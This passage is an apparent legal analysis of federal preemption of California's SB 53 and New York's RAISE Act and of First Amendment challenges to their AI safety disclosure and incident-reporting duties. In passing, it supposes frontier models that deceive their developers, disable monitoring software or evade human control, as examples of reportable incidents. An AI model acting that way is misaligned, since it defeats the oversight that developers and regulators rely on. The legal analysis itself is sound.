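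Suing states also faces political opposition. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* noted that critics from both parties had objected to the December order, and EPIC points out that 40 attorneys general opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A developer that wanted to challenge SB 53 could bring the First Amendment claim itself. The department could then support the claim with a statement of interest, as it did in Minnesota, without having to establish its own right to sue.

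## How far could Congress go in displacing state disclosure laws?

Congress could displace almost everything in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Unlike the president, it can expressly preempt state law by statute. The statute has to regulate private companies or give them rights, because Congress may not order states to stop legislating. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have preempted any state AI disclosure law. The main bill before it, the FRONTIER Act, would replace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act with similar federal duties.

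### The limit from *Murphy*

In 1992, Congress barred most states from authorizing sports betting, but it did not make sports betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey later repealed its ban on sports betting at casinos and racetracks, and the major sports leagues sued. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled for New Jersey, holding that Congress can neither require a state legislature to pass a law nor forbid it from passing one. The Court was partly concerned about accountability. Voters know whom to blame if Congress bans betting itself, but they may not if Congress makes states keep their own bans.

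The leagues argued that the 1992 law was ordinary preemption. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion disagreed, because the law did not regulate private actors.

A provision worded as an order to state legislatures can still meet that condition. The Airline Deregulation Act's ban on state laws about prices, routes and services is worded that way, but the Court considered it valid because it gives airlines a federal right to set these themselves, subject only to federal limits. The betting law gave casinos no right to take bets and placed no federal limits on them, so it could only be an order to the states.

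### Would a bare moratorium be valid?

In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The proposal included no federal safety rules in exchange.

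If Congress barred states from regulating AI developers without regulating the developers itself, a state could compare the law to the sports betting law struck down in *Murphy*. Airlines, by contrast, still had a federal regulator after Congress deregulated their prices. If freedom from state law counted as a federal right by itself, Congress could rewrite almost any order to a state as a private right, and *Murphy* would limit Congress very little.

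A developer could reply that a moratorium would give private companies new freedom, while the 1992 law left New Jersey casinos unable to take sports bets. Under a moratorium, a developer could release a model without publishing a safety framework and use the federal statute as a defense if California sued. Congress has also preempted states before without adopting a federal substitute, as in 1998, when it temporarily barred new state taxes on internet access but did not impose a federal one.

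The developer has the better argument, at least for laws like SB 53 that regulate companies. Under *Murphy*, Congress must give private actors a right or a duty, but it does not have to replace every state rule it removes. The moratorium would have been harder to defend as applied to a state law governing how the state's own agencies use automated decision systems, because blocking that law would mostly interfere with how a state runs its own government.

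### Two failed attempts in 2025

The moratorium was part of a budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Budget bills are supposed to contain only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, so senators made the moratorium a condition for receiving broadband money. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version, but Blackburn withdrew her support and proposed removing the moratorium from the bill.

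The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, with only Thom Tillis opposed. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it had clearly failed.

Republicans tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025) reported on 19 November, in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, that they were circulating new preemption language. They hoped to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. However, *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes a significant backlash from Republican governors, and Congress passed the defense bill in December without the preemption language.

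### The House proposals of 2026

The next proposal offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA), Lori Trahan (D-MA) and four colleagues from both parties released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026).

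The draft closely followed state law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and all frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to a center in the Commerce Department within 15 days, as in California. The draft added audits by organizations that the center would license.

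The preemption clause drew the most criticism. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the House Democrats' AI commission declined to support the draft. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but he argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good.

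Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft over seven weeks and introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. Bullock then called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *What They're Saying*), though he still wanted some flaws fixed. The House referred the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

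Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models. The senators had not published the bill's text.

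On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress; for example, it would not require evaluators to have a license. The leaked bill would override some state laws, but Anthropic said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The leaked wording is therefore a poor guide to how Anthropic's revised bill would affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

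### How the preemption clauses differ

The June draft and the FRONTIER Act both leave states more room than the 2025 moratorium, but they divide federal and state authority differently.

| | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it covers | Laws "regulating" AI models or systems | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three subjects |
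| Duration | Ten years | Three years | No end date |
| State safety frameworks and risk summaries | Unenforceable | Probably unenforceable | Unenforceable, unless "new" spares existing laws |
| State incident reports | Unenforceable | Unclear | Unenforceable, unless "new" spares existing laws |
| Federal disclosure duties | None | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with some stricter rules |

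*Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026) quotes the June draft's ban as covering laws "targeting the development of AI models". The clause itself reads "specifically regulating the development", as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The difference could matter in court because "targeting" suggests a law's purpose, while "regulating" suggests what it does.

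Neither phrase makes clear whether the June draft would preempt SB 53. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that it would not override them. California could argue that SB 53 requires a company to describe its development work but does not control that work. That argument is weak for the safety framework, because SB 53 also requires a developer to follow the framework, including its rules on testing and internal use of models.

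Incident reports are a closer question because the June draft spares state laws on the use or deployment of AI. A report that a customer's chatbot had carried out a cyberattack seems to concern deployment, while a report that an unreleased model had deceived its own developer seems to concern development. A court might have to split a reporting duty that covers both, sparing only the part that concerns use or deployment. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questioned where development ends and deployment begins.

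### What the FRONTIER Act would do to the two state acts

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) mostly avoids that problem by listing the subjects it preempts. It bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports to government.

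The clause's effect may depend most on what "new" means. California could argue that it means obligations a state creates after Congress acts. SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, so its duties would not be new, and the bill would only stop California from adding to them. A developer could answer that "new" means any obligation beyond those in federal law. Under that reading, a state could perhaps enforce duties that match the federal ones, but not a different deadline or a longer list of subjects.

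The sponsors wanted to displace the existing laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is meant to reach. But a sponsor's summary is not part of the statute, and in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court said that judges interpreting an express preemption clause should focus on its plain wording. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new" from the clause or specifying a date.

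If the developer's reading prevailed, the clause would displace the main disclosure duties in California and New York law. It covers disclosures to "any State, member of the public, or other person", so it would reach the published frameworks, the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and the incident reports to California's emergency office and New York's new office.

Some parts of the acts might survive. States could argue that they may still require disclosure of a model's release date and supported languages, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections fall outside the three subjects. New York's ownership statement is harder to classify, because the bill covers some registration requirements related to catastrophic risk. California's AB 2013 would probably survive too, since the bill covers disclosures about a model's training only when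 they relate to catastrophic risk. States could also keep enforcing general consumer protection laws against companies that mislead customers about safety.

In return, a state attorney general could choose to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers file with the Commerce Department, and could sue over violations of the federal disclosure rules. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, the same as under SB 53, but each day would count as a separate violation, a rule SB 53 lacks. The state could not start a suit over a violation while the federal government was suing the same company over it, and any suit the state had already filed would have to wait.

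Federal incident reporting would also be broader than California's. Developers would have 72 hours to report, as in New York, and would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 requires them to report those events only if they lead to death or injury. An attorney general who opted in could therefore learn about incidents that companies do not have to report to California today.

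### Gaps between the federal and state rules

The bill might displace state duties before the federal ones are ready. Its preemption clause has no delayed start date, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to create a system for receiving incident reports. If the bill became law in March and a developer lost control of a model in May, the developer might not have to tell any state office, and the federal reporting system might not be ready. It would still have to alert law enforcement to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready, which would be an easy change to make.

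The state acts and the FRONTIER Act also differ in which developers face the heavier duties. Under the state acts, a frontier developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. A company that had spent $2 billion over that period, with revenue only slightly above $50 million, would face the heavier duties only under the federal bill. State law alone would impose them on a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $700 million on AI over three years.

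That second company would not have to publish a framework, because the preemption clause protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, not just the companies with federal duties. California could not require one, and neither could the Commerce Department, since the bill lets the department raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. This is a serious weakness if better training methods allow developers to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

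### A federal disclosure law would face the same First Amendment tests

Preemption would not settle whether government can compel these disclosures. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, so a developer could challenge it with much the same compelled-speech claim it could bring against SB 53. The federal government might have stronger evidence about national security, but the Act would have to pass the same constitutional tests.

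A federal law might be easier to challenge in one respect, because a developer could sue federal officials in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit's conflict-minerals decision would probably rule out Zauderer review for safety frameworks. The government would have a better argument for the FRONTIER Act's confidential reports, as states do for theirs.

If a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, it would have to decide whether the preemption clause was severable. Leaving the clause in place could mean that neither Congress nor the states required any disclosure. The states could argue that Congress would never have agreed to preemption without federal rules to replace theirs. *Murphy* offers some support, because the Court struck down the whole betting law after finding that its parts were not severable.

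### One national rule or many state laws?

Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks "don’t stop at state lines". A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is as dangerous in Ohio as in California.

The federal government also has classified intelligence about weapons and attackers that a state office lacks. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a state do.

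The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The patchwork is modest so far because one framework will usually satisfy both California and New York, but conflicting audit rules would strengthen their argument.

Defenders of state laws point out that California, New York and Illinois acted while Congress did not. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, objected that the June draft would turn a state floor into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reported. A ceiling would stop states from adding to the federal requirements, as they could under a federal floor, so they would have to wait for Congress even if those requirements turned out to be too weak. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the subjects that states would lose the power to regulate, but it dropped the three-year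 limit, so a mistake in the federal rules could last much longer.

State enforcement also protects against a federal administration that loses interest in the law. The FRONTIER Act keeps some of that protection by letting state attorneys general sue, but only to enforce the duties Congress wrote. A federal floor would let states correct gaps in coverage, though companies would then have to follow different rules in different states. Congress could keep the floor and reduce that burden by letting one federal incident report satisfy every state, an option SB 53 already gives California.

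## Which duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive a challenge?

Most of the duties would probably survive. Incident reports, the basic facts in a release report and the bans on false statements are fairly safe in both states. The duty to publish a safety framework is less certain, though its core would probably survive. The summaries of catastrophic risk that large developers must publish with each new model are the least likely to survive, at least in the Ninth Circuit. No court appears to have ruled on either act by 5 December 2026, so these predictions rest on rulings in other cases, some of which could still change on appeal.

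The table covers First Amendment challenges to SB 53 in the Ninth Circuit. New York's duties are nearly the same, but the Second Circuit might review some of them more leniently.

| Duty | Likely test | Closest precedent | Best attack | Best defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Intermediate scrutiny for existing practices, strict scrutiny for contested judgments | *X Corp. v. Bonta* | The state picks the topics and assumes the risk needs managing | The developer describes its own policy in its own words |
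| Basic release report | Zauderer review or intermediate scrutiny | *xAI v. Bonta* (district court) | The report is not an advertisement | It contains plain facts about a product |
| Published risk summaries | Strict scrutiny | *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, on SB 261 | They are forecasts on a disputed subject, in the state's terms | They summarize the developer's own tests of its own product |
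| Internal-use summaries | Unsettled | *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) and *Stolfi* | They are opinions about a model that nobody can buy | They are confidential, technical and not political |
| Incident reports | Unsettled, but they might pass any test | *Stolfi* | The developer must apply the state's definition to itself | They record past events that only the developer can see |
| Ban on false statements | No protection for misleading commercial claims, strict scrutiny for claims in public debate | *Central Hudson* and *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) | The ban could punish opinions about AI | It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |

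The test a court applies to several of these duties depends on whether it considers catastrophic AI risk controversial and whether it thinks safety information bears on a commercial transaction.

### Is catastrophic AI risk controversial?

A developer would argue that catastrophic AI risk is plainly a controversial subject, because experts disagree about how likely such catastrophes are and politicians disagree about whether states should regulate them. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) say only that "there is concern" that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, and New York's findings use the same phrase. In its acrylamide and glyphosate rulings, the Ninth Circuit treated scientific disagreement as enough to make a warning controversial.

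The state would answer that people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is but agree that mass casualties are bad. Both legislatures also found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and a company that voluntarily manages a risk can't easily argue that the risk is imaginary. The glyphosate case also differs, because the EPA and several foreign regulators had contradicted California's message, while no regulator appears to have found that frontier models can't cause a catastrophe.

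California's climate-risk law, SB 261, let companies write their own answers, and the Ninth Circuit still found that it probably violates the First Amendment. That ruling weakens another argument the state might make, that neither act dictates a conclusion because a developer may report that its model poses almost no risk.

A court should find it more useful to ask whether each required statement is controversial than whether AI risk as a whole is. A developer's statement that it keeps its unreleased weights on an isolated network is uncontroversial whatever one thinks of AI risk, while a statement that its model is unlikely to help anyone cause an epidemic is open to dispute. The three forms of catastrophic risk in the acts may also be disputed to different degrees. A judge might more readily accept that models can carry out cyberattacks than that one could escape its developer's control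 and kill people.

### Does safety information bear on a commercial transaction?

The developer's best point is that the people in danger usually aren't its customers. Berkeley's cell-phone notice was about buyers' own exposure to radiation. But a law firm that uses a chatbot to summarize contracts learns little about that product from a report on whether the same model could help a terrorist.

But greenhouse gas emissions also harm mostly outsiders, and the Ninth Circuit still treated reports of a company's own emissions as commercial speech because they inform investors about future returns. A developer whose model contributed to a billion-dollar disaster would face lawsuits and might have to withdraw the product. Investors would want to know about that risk, as would businesses that had built services on the model. Some of the dangers also fall on customers directly, since a model that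 can evade its user's control might do so inside a customer's computer network.

*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) also helps California, because it supports the idea that statements about how a company operates can be part of selling its products. Nike had publicly defended working conditions at the factories that made its shoes, and a California resident sued, saying the company's claims were false. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech because Nike made factual claims about its own business to an audience that included potential customers. But federal judges don't have to follow a state court on the First Amendment, and Nike had chosen to speak, whereas SB 53 requires developers to make disclosures.

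The state therefore has a reasonable argument when a model is on sale and a much weaker one when the developer uses it only in-house. Its case would be stronger with evidence that customers and investors read system cards before deciding what to buy or fund. The findings in SB 53 mention consumer protection and competition but mostly discuss public safety and public trust.

### Publishing a safety framework

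In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech, and a safety framework is a company policy. The developer chooses its wording, thresholds and safeguards. The law firm Akerman compares the similar duty in Illinois's SB 315 to securities law, because the state requires disclosure and leaves others to judge what the company discloses.

The developer would object that SB 53 goes further than AB 587, the content-moderation law that X defeated. A platform with no policy on disinformation could comply with AB 587 by saying so. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so even a developer that considers these risks imaginary has to adopt protocols and describe them under ten headings chosen by the state.

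California could reply that making a company adopt safety procedures regulates its conduct, much as a state can make a factory prepare an emergency plan, and that the published framework only describes those procedures. This argument works well for topics such as cybersecurity and internal governance. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument about the children's design code, but that law made companies decide which online content was harmful to children.

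A developer could argue that its case resembles the design code case because safeguards control what a model says. If it trains a model to refuse questions about pathogens, the state is arguably making it censor speech. The definition of catastrophic risk weakens this argument by excluding information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The weapons category also covers only expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon, which is very different from the political posts and material about eating disorders in the earlier cases.

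The weakest part of the framework duty is the requirement that a developer publish "a justification" within 30 days of materially modifying its framework. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished a company's policies from its reasons for them, and this clause requires reasons. A developer might have dropped a test because its executives no longer believe a certain danger is real, and might not want to discuss that publicly. California could reduce the problem by accepting a short factual explanation, such as "we replaced this test with a newer one".

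New York requires a developer to describe how it "handles" each topic, which sounds more like a request for actual practice than California's "approaches" does, and that helps the state. But New York also requires the answer "in detail", so a developer could more easily argue that the duty is burdensome.

If a court applied intermediate scrutiny, the state would have to show that publication directly advances its goal. Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. A challenger would argue that unverified promises do little for safety. The state would answer that both acts penalize large developers for breaking those promises, and that publication helps employees, researchers and customers notice when a developer breaks one.

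The framework duty would probably survive for most of the ten topics. A court might still strike down the justification clause or the requirement to publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### Publishing basic facts and risk summaries at release

The basic release report should be easy to defend, because release dates and supported languages are facts, and a developer's intended uses and restrictions are normally part of its terms of sale. The main danger is a broad ruling for xAI in its appeal over training-data summaries. If xAI won on its other arguments, about trade secrets and vagueness, the ruling would probably affect other transparency laws less, as Transformer notes.

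The risk summaries are much more vulnerable because they resemble the reports required by SB 261. Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* quotes the business groups that challenged California's climate laws, who said the laws made companies express a "speculative, noncommercial, controversial, and politically-charged message". A developer could make nearly the same argument against SB 53, because it must publish its assessment of catastrophic risk, a term the state defined.

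California's best response is that these assessments concern the developer's own product. An AI developer can test its model and report what it found, whereas a company writing an SB 261 report had to predict outside events. SB 53 also requires only summaries of assessments the developer conducted under its own framework, so the developer doesn't have to write a new opinion for the state.

California made a similar argument in *X Corp.*, stressing that companies had to report only policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit called that fact "immaterial or at least non-dispositive". The argument is even weaker for SB 53, because the framework duty requires large developers to address how they assess catastrophic risk even if they have no existing policy.

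If strict scrutiny applied, preventing mass casualties would surely count as a compelling interest. The state would have more difficulty showing that less restrictive alternatives would not work. According to Morrison Foerster, the court in *Sanchez* thought California could have encouraged voluntary disclosures. Both legislatures anticipated this argument by finding that voluntary disclosures by AI developers were not consistent and sufficient. Those findings help, but a court will want evidence for them. The state could compare several developers' system cards and show which important tests each one left out.

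A second alternative is confidential filing, which SB 53 already uses. Large developers send confidential summaries of internal-use risks to the Office of Emergency Services, and a challenger would ask why they can't send the release summaries there too. California could respond that independent researchers catch mistakes a small state office would miss, and that customers can't act on a document they never see. Those are good reasons to publish test results, but less convincing reasons to publish the developer's opinion of those results.

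A court need not strike the whole paragraph. Large developers must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part and what other steps the developers took under their frameworks. Those are facts about past events, so a requirement to publish them could survive even if the assessments themselves became voluntary.

### Rewriting the risk summary as a list of tests

A legislature could avoid much of this trouble by asking what a developer did instead of what it concluded. A rewritten duty might require a large developer to list, before each release, the tests it ran for help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of human control. For each test, it would give:

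- what the test measured and how many tasks it contained;
- the date and the version of the model;
- who ran it;
- whether the model's safeguards were switched on;
- the result.

The developer would have to disclose any category in which it ran no test, but it would not have to say how dangerous the model is.

Under the present law, a developer about to release a model might write in its summary, "We judge that this model poses a low risk of contributing to a biological attack." Under the rewritten duty, it would write, "In March, an outside laboratory gave the model 200 questions about virology experiments with its safeguards switched off, and the model answered 124 correctly."

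The new sentence records a past event involving the company's own product, so it is similar to a report of a company's own emissions, a requirement the Ninth Circuit upheld under intermediate scrutiny. The developer no longer has to decide whether a disaster is "foreseeable and material", so it isn't describing its work through the state's definition. A court that reads *Zauderer* broadly might apply that case's lenient test, because the score is a fact regardless of any dispute about AI risk.

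The state's burden would also be lighter. To defend the present summary under strict scrutiny, the state has to show that nothing less restrictive would work. Under intermediate scrutiny, it could say its purpose is to inform customers and investors. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit accepted as a matter of common sense that publishing drug-price information informs buyers, and the same reasoning would apply to test results.

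Developers could still object that the state chooses the three categories, and that a score of 62 percent under the heading "biological weapons" may alarm a reader who doesn't know that a trained biologist would score higher. In the glyphosate case, the court considered the overall impression even though each sentence might have been true. The legislature should therefore let the developer add any context it likes, as Berkeley let phone shops do.

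A requirement to disclose facts can also fail a challenge. California's law on addictive social media feeds, SB 976, required platforms to publish figures on how many minors used them. Judge Edward Davila blocked that requirement in December 2024 because he saw no reason to think that publishing the numbers would reduce minors' use of social media. A legislature that required disclosure of test results only to "prevent catastrophe" could face the same objection, so it should say who will use the results and for what.

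The rewritten duty also has a practical weakness, because a developer could avoid embarrassing results by running fewer tests. Having to publish "we ran no test" would discourage this somewhat. The state could require particular tests, but it would then be regulating how companies develop models, and it would have to keep the tests up to date. Under the rewritten duty, readers would also lose the developer's own conclusion, which may be the most useful sentence in a system card for those without technical training.

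California has moved in the opposite direction. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the later act removed requirements to disclose testing. That reduced the burden on developers, but the remaining duty relies more on judgment and is therefore harder to defend in court.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

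The summaries of internal-use risk contain the same kind of judgment as the published ones. *Stolfi* left open whether strict scrutiny applies to a confidential report that isn't commercial speech, so the outcome of a challenge would depend largely on whether a court sees these assessments as technical or ideological.

The state's best comparison may be with chemical plants. Since 1999, federal rules have required many plants that hold hazardous chemicals to file risk management plans with the EPA. A plant must estimate how far a worst-case release would spread and how many people live within that distance. These estimates predict harm in a format the government chose, and few people would call them ideological. If every such report had to survive strict scrutiny, much ordinary safety regulation would be in doubt.

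A developer could reply that a plant can use formulas and published tables to calculate how chlorine gas would spread, while nobody has a comparable formula for an AI model that deceives its developer. On this argument, an internal-use summary is closer to an opinion. The distinction is fair today, but it would matter less if developers agreed on standard tests.

The wording also limits the burden, because a developer has to summarize only the assessments it makes. This duty is more likely to survive than the duty to publish summaries.

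### Incident reports

Of the important duties, incident reporting is the most likely to survive a challenge. A report describes something that has already happened to the developer's own system, and the state usually has no other way to learn about it. Both acts also let members of the public report incidents, but an outsider is unlikely to know if a model disabled its monitoring software during an internal project.

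The developer's best objection is that it must apply the state's definition to its own conduct when it gives "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident". The burden is heaviest for a deceptive model, because the definition requires the developer to judge future risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists New York's 72-hour deadline among the main differences from California. That deadline adds to the burden because a company may have to report before it understands what went wrong.

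Several features of the acts answer this objection. An incident report needs only a short and plain statement, it stays confidential, and the developer can amend it. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the RAISE Act also does not stop a large developer from arguing that someone else was responsible for the harm. Reporting an incident is therefore not an admission of blame. In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit found it important that companies reporting their own emissions did not have to "attribute culpability", as quoted by WilmerHale.

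New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. This could make a company supply evidence against itself, but corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination.

Even under strict scrutiny, the state would have a reasonable case. It needs to know about a dangerous incident to respond to it, and the acts require little beyond the facts. The category for deceptive models is the only part a court might plausibly sever and strike down.

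### The ban on false statements

The bans on materially false or misleading statements don't compel anyone to speak, so the tests for compelled speech don't apply. Under *Central Hudson*, the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so the state can penalize a developer that falsely tells customers an outside laboratory tested its model for cyberattack skills.

Noncommercial statements get more protection than commercial ones. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. The justices agreed that governments may punish fraud, but a majority would not treat a false statement as unprotected just because it is false.

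The bans on misleading statements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act extend beyond advertisements and required documents. If a chief executive said in a television debate that fears of AI catastrophe are nonsense and that the company's models couldn't hurt anyone, the attorney general might call that a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The company would have a strong defense, because the executive was taking part in a public argument about AI policy.

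The acts' exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect most honest forecasts, though a sincere but unreasonable opinion might still lead to a penalty. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A court could borrow that rule here. An executive who was merely too optimistic in saying "we believe the model is safe" would then not be liable, but one who said it after hiding a failed safety test could be.

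A general challenge to the bans will therefore almost certainly fail. A developer would do better to wait for an enforcement action that goes too far and challenge that.

### How would New York's act fare in the Second Circuit?

The Second Circuit's broader reading of *Zauderer* would let New York defend the factual parts of the RAISE Act without proving that developers mislead anyone. Public safety is also a stronger purpose than consumer curiosity, which that court has held is not enough by itself to justify a compelled disclosure.

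The safety framework duty benefits most from this approach. In *X Corp. v. James*, Judge Cronan treated a platform's statement of its own content policies as a fact about its service. On that reasoning, a developer's statement of how it handles dangerous capabilities is also a fact, even though the policy rests on opinions about risk. The duty would then get lenient review, and New York would probably win.

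The published risk summaries benefit less. Zauderer review still requires a disclosure to be purely factual and uncontroversial, and a forecast of catastrophe is hard to fit into that category in any circuit. New York could argue that the summary only reports the historical fact of what the developer's assessment concluded, and Cronan might accept that. But under that argument any opinion would count as a fact once someone had written it down, and the Second Circuit might be unwilling to go that far after *NIFLA*.

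At least one district judge in New York has been less receptive than Cronan. In *Volokh v. James*, the trial court applied strict scrutiny to the Hateful Conduct Law as a mandatory transparency law, as Goldman pointed out in 2024. New York's highest court later narrowed the law.

A developer that regards its model as speech could argue that New York's registration rule, which requires a statement of ownership and contact details, is a license to speak. SB 53 does not raise this issue. Courts are most suspicious of licensing when officials can decide whom to refuse, but the RAISE Act gives the office no express power to reject a complete statement. Businesses also routinely provide these facts when they register with a state.

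### Challenging a whole duty after *Moody*

A developer that wants a court to strike down a duty for everyone has to bring a facial challenge. The Supreme Court explained how courts must handle these challenges in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida social media laws. The lower courts had considered mainly how the laws would affect Facebook's news feed and YouTube's homepage. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that they also had to consider other services the laws might cover, such as how Gmail filters messages or Etsy displays customer reviews.

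When a law is challenged on its face, *Moody* requires the court to determine everything the law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and compare them with the rest. The court can hold the law facially invalid only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. For provisions that required platforms to explain their moderation decisions, Justice Kagan said the question was whether the disclosures unduly burden expression, and cited *Zauderer*. States can use that passage to argue that *Zauderer* review is not limited to advertising, although the Court did not decide the point.

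The Ninth Circuit has since applied *Moody* in different ways. In *X Corp.*, it found the comparison easy because AB 587's reporting clauses raised the same problem for every company. A year later, on 9 September 2025, NetChoice failed to persuade the court to block SB 976's limits on personalized feeds for minors. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* reports that the court criticized NetChoice for not building a record of how the limits affected companies' expression.

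The published risk summaries look more like the duty in *X Corp.*, because every large developer has to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk. California would try to show that the summaries vary, since one company might publish mostly test scores and another mostly opinions. If enough of the summaries consisted of facts, the unconstitutional applications might not outweigh the constitutional ones.

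A facial attack on the framework duty would be harder because the court would have to examine ten topics, and a rule about describing cybersecurity raises different questions from a rule about describing capability thresholds. The challenger could avoid this problem by attacking one clause at a time, as X did. A facial attack on incident reporting would almost certainly fail, since most reports would contain almost entirely facts about past events.

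A developer could instead challenge a duty only as applied to itself. When the Ninth Circuit narrowed the injunction against the children's design code in March 2026, it suggested that NetChoice could have brought such a claim for some of its members, according to Legal Newsline. But in the SB 976 case, NetChoice lacked standing to challenge the feed rules for its members because the court would have needed to review each member's algorithm, a problem that a developer suing on its own behalf doesn't have.

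An as-applied claim is especially attractive here because so few companies are large frontier developers. A company that rejects the state's idea of catastrophic risk could give the court its own draft summary and identify the sentences it doesn't believe. It wouldn't need evidence from competitors, some of which have supported these laws. But a win would free only that company from the duty.

### What would remain if the risk summaries fell?

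A court could easily strike the published risk summaries from either act, because each act puts them in their own paragraph, separate from the basic release report, and includes a severability clause. California courts normally keep the valid parts of a law with such a clause, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *X Corp.* Without the summaries, developers would still have to publish frameworks and basic release reports, report incidents and avoid false statements.

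A model would then be subject to less reporting after release than during in-house use. Large developers would still send the state confidential summaries about models they use in-house, but neither the state nor the public would receive an assessment of a model on release unless the developer chose to publish one.

New York's office could close that gap by asking for release assessments in confidence, because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements. California's emergency office has no comparable power, so the legislature would probably have to pass an amendment. However, each new rule in New York would give developers something else to challenge.

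### How to draft a disclosure law that lasts

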